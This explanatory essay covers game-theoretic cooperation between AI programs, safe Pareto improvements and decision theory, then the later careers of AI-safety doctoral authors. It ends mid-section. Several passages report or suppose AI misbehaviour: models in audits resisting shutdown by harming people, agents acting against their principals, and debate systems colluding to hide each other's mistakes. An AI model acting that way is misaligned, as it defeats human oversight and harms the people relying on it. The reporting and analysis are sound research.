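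But an extra space in one program makes the two programs different, and then both robots barge. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this problem with two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, whoever spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units, and if both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000. The funds could publish the code of the AI systems that manage their money, but each system would have code for its own town, so the two programs would not match exactly.

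A group that included Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky proposed using proofs instead. On AXRP, Oesterheld explains a simple version, a program that searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too, and cooperates if it finds one. When the program faces a copy of itself, both halves of that statement mean the same thing, so the proof is easy, even if one copy has a few extra spaces in its code. However, it is hard to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do.

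### A program that simulates its opponent

Oesterheld's program uses simulation and needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the payoffs are the robots' 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program that always barges earns 5 if the simulating program gives way outright and 1 if it doesn't, or 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. A copy of the simulating program earns 3. Barging only some of the time also earns less than 3. For example, a program that barges half the time earns about 2.3. With these payoffs, two copies of the simulating program are in equilibrium when ε is at most ⅓.

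If each program always simulated the other, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld's program avoids this because each run has a 5% chance of giving way without simulating the other program, which ends the chain. The average chain contains 19 simulations, and the chance that a chain is still going after 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. When the last program gives way, the one above copies it, and so on up to the two real robots.

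Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The same method turns other strategies that react only to the last move into programs for a game played only once, and the programs keep some of the strategies' properties. For instance, tit for tat and the simulating program both lose a little to an opponent that always defects. The program earns 0.95 against a robot that always barges.

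The program also gives way to a robot that would give way to anyone, so it earns 3 when it could earn 5. Filan thought this was a pity, because most things in the world aren't strategic opponents. Oesterheld replied that an opponent might choose at random between a program that always gives way and one that gives way only to programs that wouldn't exploit the first. A program that exploits the first would then lose out against the second.

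### Three or more players

The method fails if there is a third robot and each program simulates both of the others. Each run has a 5% chance of stopping immediately and otherwise starts two more, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. If *f* is the probability that a run finishes, then *f* = 0.05 + 0.95*f*². The smaller solution applies, *f* = 0.05/0.95, so the programs finish only about 5% of the time.

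Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by controlling the random numbers that the programs use. Each program receives a long list of random numbers and finds the first one below ε. The position of that number determines how many earlier rounds the program simulates. It gives the simulated programs the same list with some of the first entries removed, so they simulate fewer rounds and all of them stop. Because the programs now see several past rounds, they can also use strategies that depend on a longer history, such as never forgiving a defection.

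If all the players receive the same list, these programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. Tennenholtz's code-comparing programs can sustain about the same range of outcomes, but they require identical code.

With separate lists, the players can't coordinate their punishments. In one example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If one pirate's program runs off three-quarters of the time, the other two simulate it with their own random numbers, so each independently catches it at most three-quarters of the time. At best, both hire lawyers in 9/16 of cases, and the cheat still averages 10.75 pieces. Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness,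 programs that work only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation among these pirates.

Simulating the same opponent more than once sometimes helps. Suppose one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player. Sending doubles it to $6, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the first player's program runs one simulation and sends the money only if the simulated opponent returns $4, the second player can profit by keeping everything a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of the $2 from always returning $4. If the program runs two simulations and sends the money only if the opponent returns $4 in both, the same strategy earns only $1.69 on average.

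These are good answers to a precise question, but shared randomness is a demanding requirement. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of random numbers, and players would have to agree on which to use and how. Oesterheld accepted this as a drawback of the newer programs. If players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still stop, but the theorem about what they can achieve no longer applies.

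### Making conflict less costly

Reading each other's code doesn't tell players which of many possible agreements to choose. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for something that players could accept without settling which agreement to choose. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each can raise an army or not, and can demand the desert or yield it. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

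| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia: army, demand | Bobbesia: army, yield | Bobbesia: no army, demand | Bobbesia: no army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, yield | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, yield | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army and yielding always leaves a country better off than having no army, so both countries raise armies. Each then wants to make demands while the other yields, but if both make demands, they fight a devastating war.

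The two parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives, Alice and Bob, and don't know what they will do. The parliaments could instead agree to toss a coin for the desert, and the toss would be worth 1 to each on average. But if Aliceland expects Bob to back down, it expects to get 2 by leaving the decision to the representatives, so it will refuse the coin toss.

Instead, the parliaments can tell Alice and Bob to choose only between the two options without an army, and to treat the outcome where both demand as if it were worth −5 to each. Alice and Bob then face the same strategic problem as before. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand without armies, which is actually worth 1 to each country. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before, so neither country can end up worse off, and each gains 6 whenever there would have been a war. This is a *safe Pareto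 improvement*, and the parliaments can recognise it without estimating the chance of war.

The argument uses *outcome correspondence*, Oesterheld and Conitzer's term for a rule linking what the representatives would do in one game to what they would do in another. Two assumptions provide the links. Removing options that are always worse than another doesn't change how the representatives play, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The first assumption reduces the desert game to its four outcomes with armies. The second matches each of those with an outcome without armies. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every safe Pareto improvement has such a correspondence, in which each outcome is linked only to outcomes at least as good for everyone.

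Each country must also have a reason to stick to the arrangement. Aliceland can instruct Alice to play the modified game if Bob's instructions are analogous, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Bobbesia can then get at most 0 by deviating, so it has no reason to deviate if it expects at least 0 from the default. The arrangement is therefore a program equilibrium, though the programs contain an unusual command to tell an expert to play a given game well.

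Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under the two assumptions. Anyone can check a proposed improvement quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. The problem is much easier if the parliaments can invent new options for their representatives and assign any achievable payoffs to those options.

In the longer journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer add cases where only one side has to change its instructions. For example, two robots share a resource, and one wastes effort guarding it because the other might steal it. If the potential thief's owner commits it not to steal, the other robot no longer needs to guard the resource. Such a change is easier to arrange than one that both owners have to make.

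### Newer kinds of safe improvement

The original scheme requires each side to trust that the other has changed what its representative pursues. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify after the game, which may be more realistic. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) generalises the theory to allow any assumptions about how outcomes in different games correspond. It also allows improvements to be judged by any ranking of outcomes, not only by whether every player is better off.

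Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work with *token games*, in which players write their choices on paper after committing to real actions that depend on what they write. In one example, two drivers play chicken. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. The payoffs total 6 in every outcome except the crash.

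The drivers can agree never to crash. They play one of the good outcomes instead, and pay each other so that both end up with whatever their written choices would have given them. If both write "dare", each must still end up with −9, or they would have a reason to write something different. That leaves 24 units, which they promise to an outsider who buys the right to them in advance. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. If an outsider pays that much, each driver is about 0.33 better off, whatever they write.

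The scheme assumes that the drivers can make such payments and that the outsider can't influence how they play. But the outsider, unlike the drivers, has no stake in how the game turns out and can treat the purchase as an ordinary bet.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games at each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Letting the players pay each other made token games much more likely to offer a safe improvement. It also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to choose, because a payment moves value from one player to the other.

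### Newcomb's problem

Two robots that run the same program and meet at a door will probably make the same choice. Should one give way because its copy will then give way too? Philosophers have debated a similar question since 1969, when Robert Nozick drew attention to *Newcomb's problem*. A person can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both.

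*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average and people who take both get $101,000, so the theory recommends taking one. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. It recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change whether the money is already in the box, and taking both adds $1,000 either way.

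The theories also differ on what the robots should do. If the other robot makes the same choice with probability *p*, a robot that gives way has an average payoff of 3*p*, and one that barges has an average payoff of *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Evidential theory therefore recommends giving way if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal theory recommends barging even against an exact copy, because one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's.

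Software agents often interact with exact copies of themselves, which people rarely do. Conitzer and Oesterheld complain that philosophers give little guidance on how to build an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory, so some of the group's research is about how learning agents behave. Oesterheld, Skalse and two colleagues found that agents using a common form of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, behave more like causal theorists. Oesterheld, Conitzer and others have also described learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour. It is not yet known whether these methods would work between near-copies in complicated real settings.

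Oesterheld and Conitzer also contributed to the philosophical debate in 2021, with a case where a causal theorist seems to lose money predictably. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has predicted the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy and put $3 in each box it predicted the buyer wouldn't take. The seller can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so the buyer must think at least one box has at least an even chance of containing $3. A causal theorist values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box the buyer takes contains money only a quarter of the time, so the purchase loses 25 cents on average.

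A causal decision theorist can reply that some sellers are set up to punish sensible buyers. I find that less convincing when the buyer could foresee the loss and walk away.

### Agents that don't know which copy they are

An AI agent may also be unsure where or when it is running. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of a car whose AI takes over in an emergency and then forgets that it did. Half of all drivers are good and cause one emergency, while the other half are bad and cause two. Some philosophers say that when the AI takes over, the probability that the driver is good is ½, because half of all drivers are good. Others say it is ⅓, because only one emergency in three involves a good driver.

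The right answer seems to depend on the decision theory. If someone offers the AI a bet at every emergency that wins 3 when the driver is good and loses 2 when the driver is bad, an AI that always accepts wins 3 on each good driver and loses 4 on each bad one. It loses 0.5 per car on average.

A causal theorist who assigns probability ⅓ to winning calculates an expected gain of ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −0.33 and declines. An evidential theorist who assigns probability ½ counts both of the bad driver's bets, because accepting now is a sign of accepting the other time. This gives ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5, so that agent also declines. But a causal theorist who assigns probability ½ calculates ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, accepts, and loses money. Roughly, ⅓ works with causal decision theory and ½ with evidential decision theory, although this depends on which versions of the theories one uses.

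An agent's uncertainty about whether it is being simulated could also encourage cooperation. Suppose one agent simulates another before deciding whether to trust it with money. The second agent can't tell whether it is the simulation, so it might return some of the money it receives, because keeping everything could show the first agent that it is untrustworthy. How much it should return depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a simulation, so the designers would need to work out how it should estimate that probability.

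In game theory, an agent that forgets in this way has *imperfect recall*. Tewolde has studied how hard it is to compute good strategies for such agents, and has also worked on *game symmetries*, which are ways of swapping the players or their options without changing the game. A paper by Tewolde and four co-authors, listed on the conference-talk website Underline, is about computing these symmetries and the equilibria that respect them.

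Symmetry can prevent copies from taking different roles. Suppose two identical robots each earn 1 if exactly one of them goes through a door, and nothing otherwise. They would do best to choose one to go, but if nothing distinguishes them, they can only follow the same policy. Their best policy is then for each to go independently with probability ½, which succeeds half the time.

I found no statement by Tewolde of a safety motive. The fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation shows that a funder thought the research was relevant to cooperation between AI systems, but not why Tewolde chose the subject.

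### Could real AI systems use these results?

One objection is that companies keep their code secret. Many trading firms already use programs that deal with each other, but one firm's gain is largely another's loss, so they have little reason to reveal how the programs work. Oesterheld replied on AXRP that other organisations might publish their code because doing so would make cooperation possible. Governments already do something like this when they publish laws and constitutions that limit how they can act.

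Publishing code isn't enough, however, because the other side must also know that the published program is the one that will act. Running a rival's large model could also be expensive, and the rival may not want to hand it over.

Language models make partial transparency easier. If two people use the same model, each could show the other the prompt they gave it, and neither would need to understand how the model works. Oesterheld suggests that seeing only part of a program could even be an advantage, because full transparency allows so many outcomes, including bad ones. In a related paper, the agents see only a signal of how similar they are, and under some conditions all the new equilibria are good.

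Safe Pareto improvements depend less on reading code. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the two parliaments could sign a contract that takes effect only when both have signed. The weak point of safe Pareto improvements is the assumption that representatives play equivalent games in the same way. A language model might bargain differently when the word "war" disappears from its instructions, even if the payoffs stay the same. If Alice demands the desert more often because she knows that no army is involved, Bobbesia could end up worse off than under the default. Developers could test this on existing models, which I think would be more useful than proving more theorems about ideal representatives.

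A good equilibrium also helps only if agents find it. In experiments with both repeated games and program games, standard learning algorithms usually learned to defect. The theorems show what a careful designer could achieve, but they don't predict what systems will do if nobody designs them to cooperate.

### Could commitments make conflict worse?

The ability to make commitments also helps agents threaten each other, and some program equilibria are very unfair. For example, one robot could always give way while the other gives way only 60% of the time and threatens to barge every time if its rival submits any other program. The first robot earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the second earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first firm accepts this because its robot would otherwise earn 1.

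The problem is worse when both sides make demands at once. Two AI systems might each commit to taking 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same, and neither could then back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* accepts that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, but argues that it also lets agents verify cooperative commitments, including safe Pareto improvements.

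I think this is a reasonable reply, because a safe Pareto improvement doesn't require anyone to give up a demand. If Aliceland and Bobbesia both insist on the desert, they still fail to agree, but nobody dies. But the improvement has to be in place before either side makes an irreversible threat, and the two sides may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this second problem in their original paper. It is fairly harmless in the desert example, since a side that refuses every improvement risks a war, but a side that expects its rival to give in might still hold out for a better one.

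Cooperation between AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that pricing programs could learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, at customers' expense. Some proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on having systems compete, for example by criticising each other's answers in a debate. Two systems that could read each other's code might agree to stay quiet about each other's mistakes. Developers who use this research therefore need to decide which systems shouldn't be able to make agreements, and prevent those systems from reading each other's code.

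## Where the authors went and what they work on now

At least four of the seven authors still work on AI safety: Leike, Everitt, Hadfield-Menell and Oesterheld. Of these, only Everitt still works mainly on the subject of his thesis. The other three now spend most of their time on trained models or policy. The later jobs of Catt, Carey and Fox are unconfirmed.

| Author | First job found after the doctorate | Latest job found | Recent work compared with the thesis |
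|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Six-month fellowship at FHI | Anthropic, Alignment Science team (2026) | Left the subject for trained models |
| Everitt | DeepMind (there by August 2022) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Continues it and applies it to trained models |
| Catt | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Continued it in 2023 |
| Carey | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Fox | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
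| Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor at MIT (July 2021) | Associate professor at MIT (late 2026) | Continues a small part; mostly trained models and policy |
| Oesterheld | Redwood Research | Redwood Research (October 2026) | Applies some of it to trained models |

### Leike: from AIXI to language models

Leike spent six months as a postdoctoral fellow at FHI in Oxford before joining DeepMind, according to *Jan Leike*, MDWiki's copy of a Wikipedia article. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, a podcast interview from his time at DeepMind, also describes him as an FHI research associate.

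At DeepMind, Leike worked on training agents from human judgements. The selected papers on his homepage, as of March 2025, include a 2017 paper on this method, written with Christiano and others, and the 2018 paper that made the case for reward modelling. Everitt co-wrote the second, so two of Hutter's students were working together on trained agents within two years of Leike's thesis.

Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021 and applied the same idea to language models, where people compared the models' answers. He worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4. This work is probably the most widely used by any of the seven authors, and none of it depends on the theorems in his thesis.

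In June 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever became co-leaders of OpenAI's "superalignment" project, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people. Nobody can yet test that directly, so the team had a weaker model supervise a stronger one. For example, the weak model might answer 60% of questions correctly, and the strong one 90% if it trained on the right answers. If the strong model instead trains on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and reaches 80%, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points between them, a score of two-thirds. A score near 1 would suggest that people could supervise a system that knows more than they do.

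Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024. According to his January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved*, the team there measured alignment mainly by automated auditing. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. A third model judges the transcript. Leike reported large improvements over six months in 2025. One failure, in which models working as agents acted against the people they worked for, almost disappeared after the team added targeted training data.

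This is close to the problem in the off-switch game, where a machine has a reason to resist shutdown. But Leike doesn't mention assistance games or any other idealised agent in his post. The fix he describes combined example answers, practice prompts and extra data for the reward model.

Leike thinks the hard part is still unsolved, because these methods depend on researchers understanding what a model produces. He plans to build a model that does alignment research as well as his team and is at least as trustworthy, and have it work on systems that people can't understand. A commenter objected that many copies of one model would share the same blind spots. Scientists catch errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. Leike suggests, among other things, having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but this wouldn't catch a mistake that every copy makes.

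He has continued to research this plan. In 2026, Leike and four colleagues wrote a paper about an automated researcher that works on the weak-supervisor problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites that paper and lists him in its acknowledgements for his comments.

Leike's exact position in late 2026 is less clear. MATS's December 2025 profile, *Jan Leike*, says he co-leads the Alignment Science team, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes him in 2026 as leading it. But *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls Evan Hubinger the alignment science lead in September. The two may share the job. Hubinger was also much gloomier than Leike had been in January. When a colleague resigned and accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that the colleague was right and that Anthropic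 had no plan yet.

### Everitt: causal models of trained agents

By August 2022, Everitt was a senior researcher at DeepMind with a small team working on causal approaches to AGI safety. According to his biography for a talk that month (UCL ELLIS, 2022), he also wrote the first doctoral thesis devoted entirely to AGI safety. On his social media profile, Everitt (2025) describes himself as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and leader of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which grew out of his conversations with Carey at FHI in 2019.

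ML Anthology's *Richens, Jonathan* lists four papers from 2024 and 2025 that Everitt wrote with Jonathan Richens, a colleague at DeepMind. The best known is about whether a capable agent needs a model of the world or can instead learn directly which actions work. Everitt, Richens and David Abel proved that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned a model that can predict its environment. They also showed how to recover an approximation of that model from the agent's choices.

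Suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 70% of pushes. The robot first has to press one of two buttons. The first button wins if the door opens at least seven times, and the second wins if it opens fewer. The first is the better choice, with a 65% chance of winning. If the threshold rises to eight, that chance falls to 38%, so a competent robot switches to the second button. An observer who sees the robot switch at this point can infer that it expects the door to open on about seven pushes in ten, even if nobody can find a probability in its program.

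Everitt describes this as the third in a set of related problems. Planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a world model and a policy, and the new method works out the world model from a policy and a goal.

The theorem weakens one objection to applying AIXI to neural networks, that a network may have no model of its environment to plan with. If the network can pursue enough different goals well, it must have one. The result may also help with safety, because developers could check what an agent expects to happen before they deploy it. However, the agent has to perform fairly well on all the goals in the set, so a network that is excellent at programming but very bad at steering a robot may not qualify.

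Everitt has also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues goals. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is highly goal-directed in this sense, since "it wants cheese" predicts its behaviour well. In December 2024, he and colleagues presented a way to calculate this from a causal model. In April 2025, they tested language models on tasks made up of smaller tasks. If a model measures and stacks blocks well enough to build a tower of ten but stops at six, it isn't using all of its ability. They found that language models often fall short like this, that the shortfall is fairly consistent across tasks, and that newer models are often more goal-directed.

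*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), by other researchers, discusses both measures but warns that behaviour alone is an imperfect guide to a model's goals. In support, it cites a proof from another of Everitt's papers that observers can infer less about an agent's goals when the agent has false beliefs about the world. For example, a robot that never cleans the kitchen may not have the goal of cleaning it, or may wrongly believe that the door is locked.

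Everitt's career is the best evidence that a thesis in this field can start a research programme. He still uses causal diagrams, has presented new theorems at major conferences, and has found a way to apply the ideas to existing systems. But his is only one career, and he works at a company that can afford a small theory team.

### Hadfield-Menell: a research group at MIT

Hadfield-Menell went straight from his PhD into a university post. He started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in July 2021 and is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (online in September 2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (online in November 2026). He runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and ways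 for society to oversee AI.

The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* page lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025. Judging by their titles, only two are about a machine that works out what a person wants it to do. One of these, *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025), drops the assumption that designers can list the possible goals in advance. That assumption is a weakness of the original theory, and it caused trouble for the coffee robot, which had no concept of calories.

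Another four papers use game theory or study strategic behaviour. For instance, *Get It in Writing* (2022) studies learning agents that sign contracts with one another. The thesis dealt with contracts and incentives between machines and their owners, and this paper extends that work to groups of machines.

Most of the rest are about attacking, testing or interpreting neural networks, or about policy. Stephen Casper is the first author of 13 of the 31, including one arguing that auditors can't examine an AI system rigorously if they can only send it questions and read the answers. Casper and Hadfield-Menell also worked with thirty others, including Dragan, on a 2023 survey of the problems with training models on human feedback, the method Leike had helped to develop. Like the thesis, the survey is about what goes wrong when a machine pursues an imperfect account of what people want, but it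 covers a method that companies use and does not use the thesis's mathematics.

This roughly fits the 2021 interview in which Hadfield-Menell described assistance games as a tool for analysis rather than a design for real systems, since a researcher with that view has little reason to spend a career on the games themselves.

### Oesterheld: arguments without an answer key

Oesterheld was assistant director of FOCAL during his doctorate and is now a member of technical staff at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, online in October 2026, describes his work there on improving models' *conceptual reasoning*, meaning reasoning about questions where nobody can check the answer but people can still make progress by argument. He has done much of this work with Anthropic.

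In Newcomb's problem, for example, philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or two, so there is no agreed answer to mark a model against. But a careful reader can tell whether the model's answer takes into account that the predictor acted first, or treats evidence about what is in the closed box as influence over it.

The project is based on a prediction that AI systems will soon do most important work, including giving advice on alignment and on how to organise society. Companies already have good reasons to make models better at programming, where a test can show whether the code runs. They have less reason to improve models' philosophical arguments, and ordinary training might make those worse, for example by teaching models to flatter the user. Oesterheld's team therefore writes sets of questions and tests which training methods improve the answers.

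Oesterheld started this work before he finished his doctorate, or at about that time. He announced a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems in December 2024 and a broader set on conceptual reasoning in November 2025. The first set would probably be hard to write without years of work on decision theory. The work depends less on theorems than on the ability to spot a bad argument about a strange case, so it better supports the view that these doctorates trained people than the view that they laid foundations.

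Oesterheld continues some of his older work. He is especially interested in *acausal* interactions, in which agents that can't communicate or affect each other, such as two copies of one robot program, still choose partly on the basis of what each expects the other to do. Some of the people he mentors may work on how AI systems reason about such cases, although he expects only a small minority of applicants to have the right skills. His 2025 papers include work on side payments, game symmetries and safe Pareto improvements, and his paper with Sauerberg followed in 2026. Papers take a long time to appear, so some of these probably come from his time at Carnegie Mellon, and another year or two of publications would show how much theory he still does.

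### Catt, Carey, Fox and others nearby

There is less evidence about the other three. Catt was still publishing on universal agents in 2023, the year after his thesis. In July 2023, Carey, Fox and Everitt gave a tutorial on causal models, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Carey and Fox were still at Oxford then, about a year before their theses, so the tutorial is evidence of what they did during their doctorates, not of what they did next.

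More is known about where three of the people whose theses are too poorly documented to count went. In December 2025, the University of Oxford's page on Hammond listed him as research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, but it also listed an affiliation with FHI, which had already closed. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists Cohen as a postdoctoral researcher under Russell. He has continued to design idealised agents that would have no reason to escape human control, and has recently worked on regulation to prevent advanced agents from causing human extinction. Shah is a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. He began his doctorate working on programs that write programs, and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI in his fourth year, after he became convinced that safe AI mattered.

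### Counting the outcomes

The table counts each person's latest known employer, and the missing jobs make a large difference to the totals. The second row leaves out Catt and Fox, whose theses are borderline, and the third adds Cohen, Hammond, Skalse, Shah and Emmons.

| Group | AI company | Non-profit | University | Other | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven theses | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
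| Five clearly safety-motivated theses | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven plus five possible additions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Two of the seven authors (29%) work at AI companies. If Catt, Carey and Fox do too, the share is 71%. Among the five clear cases, only Carey's job is missing, so the share is either 40% or 60%. Industry may therefore have hired most of these authors, but the known careers don't establish it.

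The answer also depends on when one counts. Leike's first job was at a university, so counting by first job puts one author at a company, one at a non-profit and two at universities. This count is a little uncertain because the earliest job found for Everitt dates from a few years after his thesis.

### Where other Berkeley students went

AI companies hire people from many subjects, so two authors' jobs at companies may have nothing to do with the theory of idealised agents. As a rough comparison, the alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI includes 15 of its former doctoral students, who worked on subjects ranging from robotics to the ethics of machine learning. Seven are at companies, five at non-profits and three at universities.

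Four of the seven are at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The others are at Meta, the self-driving car company Cruise and a start-up. Thanard Kurutach, who went to Cruise, wrote a thesis on how robots learn, plan and act. Olivia Watkins, now at OpenAI, studied ways for people to supervise agents as they learn.

Hadfield-Menell is one of the 15. Half of the other 14 work at companies, the same share as among the four authors whose jobs are known. The match is partly luck, since one different career would move the authors' share to 25% or 75%. But it gives no reason to think companies were especially interested in this kind of theory.

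The centre's list doesn't show when each entry was last updated, and some of the jobs may be years out of date. It still says Hadfield-Menell will start as an assistant professor at MIT in 2021. The centre also attracts students who care about safety, which probably explains why a third of them went to non-profits, so the list is a poor guide to AI graduates in general. A survey of all new AI doctorates would be a fairer baseline. If most new graduates go to industry, these authors are unusual in how many did something else.

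### Staying in safety and staying with the theory

All four authors whose careers are known still work on safety, but only Everitt has kept the theory of idealised agents at the centre of his work. Oesterheld uses some of it, Hadfield-Menell's group has a small line of research on it, and Leike no longer works on it.

The record on safety is perfect partly because people who stayed in the field are easier to find. Someone who leads a safety team or a university group has several public biographies, while someone who took a job in finance may have none that mentions a thesis on AI. If Catt, Carey and Fox had all left the field, the share who stayed would be four in seven. Among the clear cases, the share is at least four in five, which is still high.

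People's reasons for moving matter when judging the theory. When Leike became interested in AGI around 2012, there was no general-purpose AI system to experiment on, so proving theorems about an imaginary one was a sensible way to start. By the time Hadfield-Menell had his own students, language models were available to anyone with a modest budget. A safety researcher might switch to them because the theory had failed, or because there was now something to test. Leike gave both reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Oesterheld seem to have moved more for the second, since both have continued to publish some theory alongside their newer work.

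Everitt and Oesterheld both applied their earlier subjects to trained models, Everitt by measuring goal-directedness and Oesterheld by testing how models reason about decisions. Leike's later work has not applied AIXI in a comparable way, perhaps because it is much harder to turn a theorem about every computable environment into a test for a language model.

### Who supervises students now

Of the four, only Hadfield-Menell has a job that normally includes supervising doctoral students. Ma, a student who joined his group in September 2023, studies how a machine can learn people's goals and preferences from open-ended conversation, and is the first author of *Open-Universe Assistance Games*. Hadfield-Menell's own thesis, written at another university, was also on assistance games.

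The centre lists Jaime Fernández Fisac, who worked on assistance games with Hadfield-Menell at Berkeley, as an assistant professor at Princeton. Their joint work replaced the original game's perfectly rational person with one who tries to teach, and its robot with one that expects to be taught. He planned to keep using models of human behaviour to make robots safer, so he may also have students working on related subjects.

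The authors outside universities teach in other ways. Oesterheld mentors researchers on the MATS programme, spending one or two hours a week with each. Of the 13 members of Everitt's working group in July 2023, two were at Google DeepMind, five were at Oxford and the rest were at other universities. Through the group, Everitt was helping to shape academic work on causal models as a company researcher, without running a university lab.

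Hutter moved from ANU to DeepMind in 2019 and describes his position at ANU as an honorary professorship (*HomePage of Marcus Hutter*). He supervised Catt's doctorate, which ran from 2018 to 2022, so for most of that time his main job was at a company in London.

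## Whether the subjects lasted after the grants ended

A subject can disappear from a department because the money ran out or because the professor left. The test here is meant to isolate the effect of the money. A subject counts as having lasted if, after the grant ended, new doctoral students in the same department took it up with other funding and published refereed work on it.

Suppose a grant runs from 2015 to 2019. A student who started in 2018 doesn't count as evidence that the subject lasted, even if the thesis appears in 2022. A student who started in 2021 on a renewal from the same donor doesn't count either, because the renewal shows only that the donor is still interested. But a few students who started in 2021 on university scholarships and published conference papers on the subject would be enough evidence.

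The test doesn't count work at other universities or at companies. A subject can thrive there after its original department has dropped it, so a separate answer below covers those places.

There is no clear case of a subject outlasting its grants at any of the four universities. At Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley the donors don't seem to have stopped giving, ANU lost its professor, and there is too little evidence from Oxford to tell.

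### Students with their own money

A lab's grants don't reliably show who paid its students. At least four of the seven authors (Leike, Carey, Fox and Oesterheld) had their own funding. Leike thanks ANU for scholarships that removed "any financial worries", while MIRI and Google DeepMind helped only with travel or workshops. If Hutter had lost every grant in 2014, Leike could probably still have written his thesis.

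Oesterheld's case is more surprising, because FOCAL had plenty of money. The Future of Life Institute lists Oesterheld in its class of 2023, and *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* credits the institute's PhD fellowship on existential risk from AI with funding Oesterheld's share of the work. So a third party paid for research that most readers would attribute to FOCAL and its donors.

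Fellowships make a subject less fragile than the sceptics suggest, since a student who has one can continue when the supervisor's grant ends. But they also weaken the test, because a new student on an outside fellowship may be better evidence about the donor than about the department.

### Carnegie Mellon: the donors are still paying

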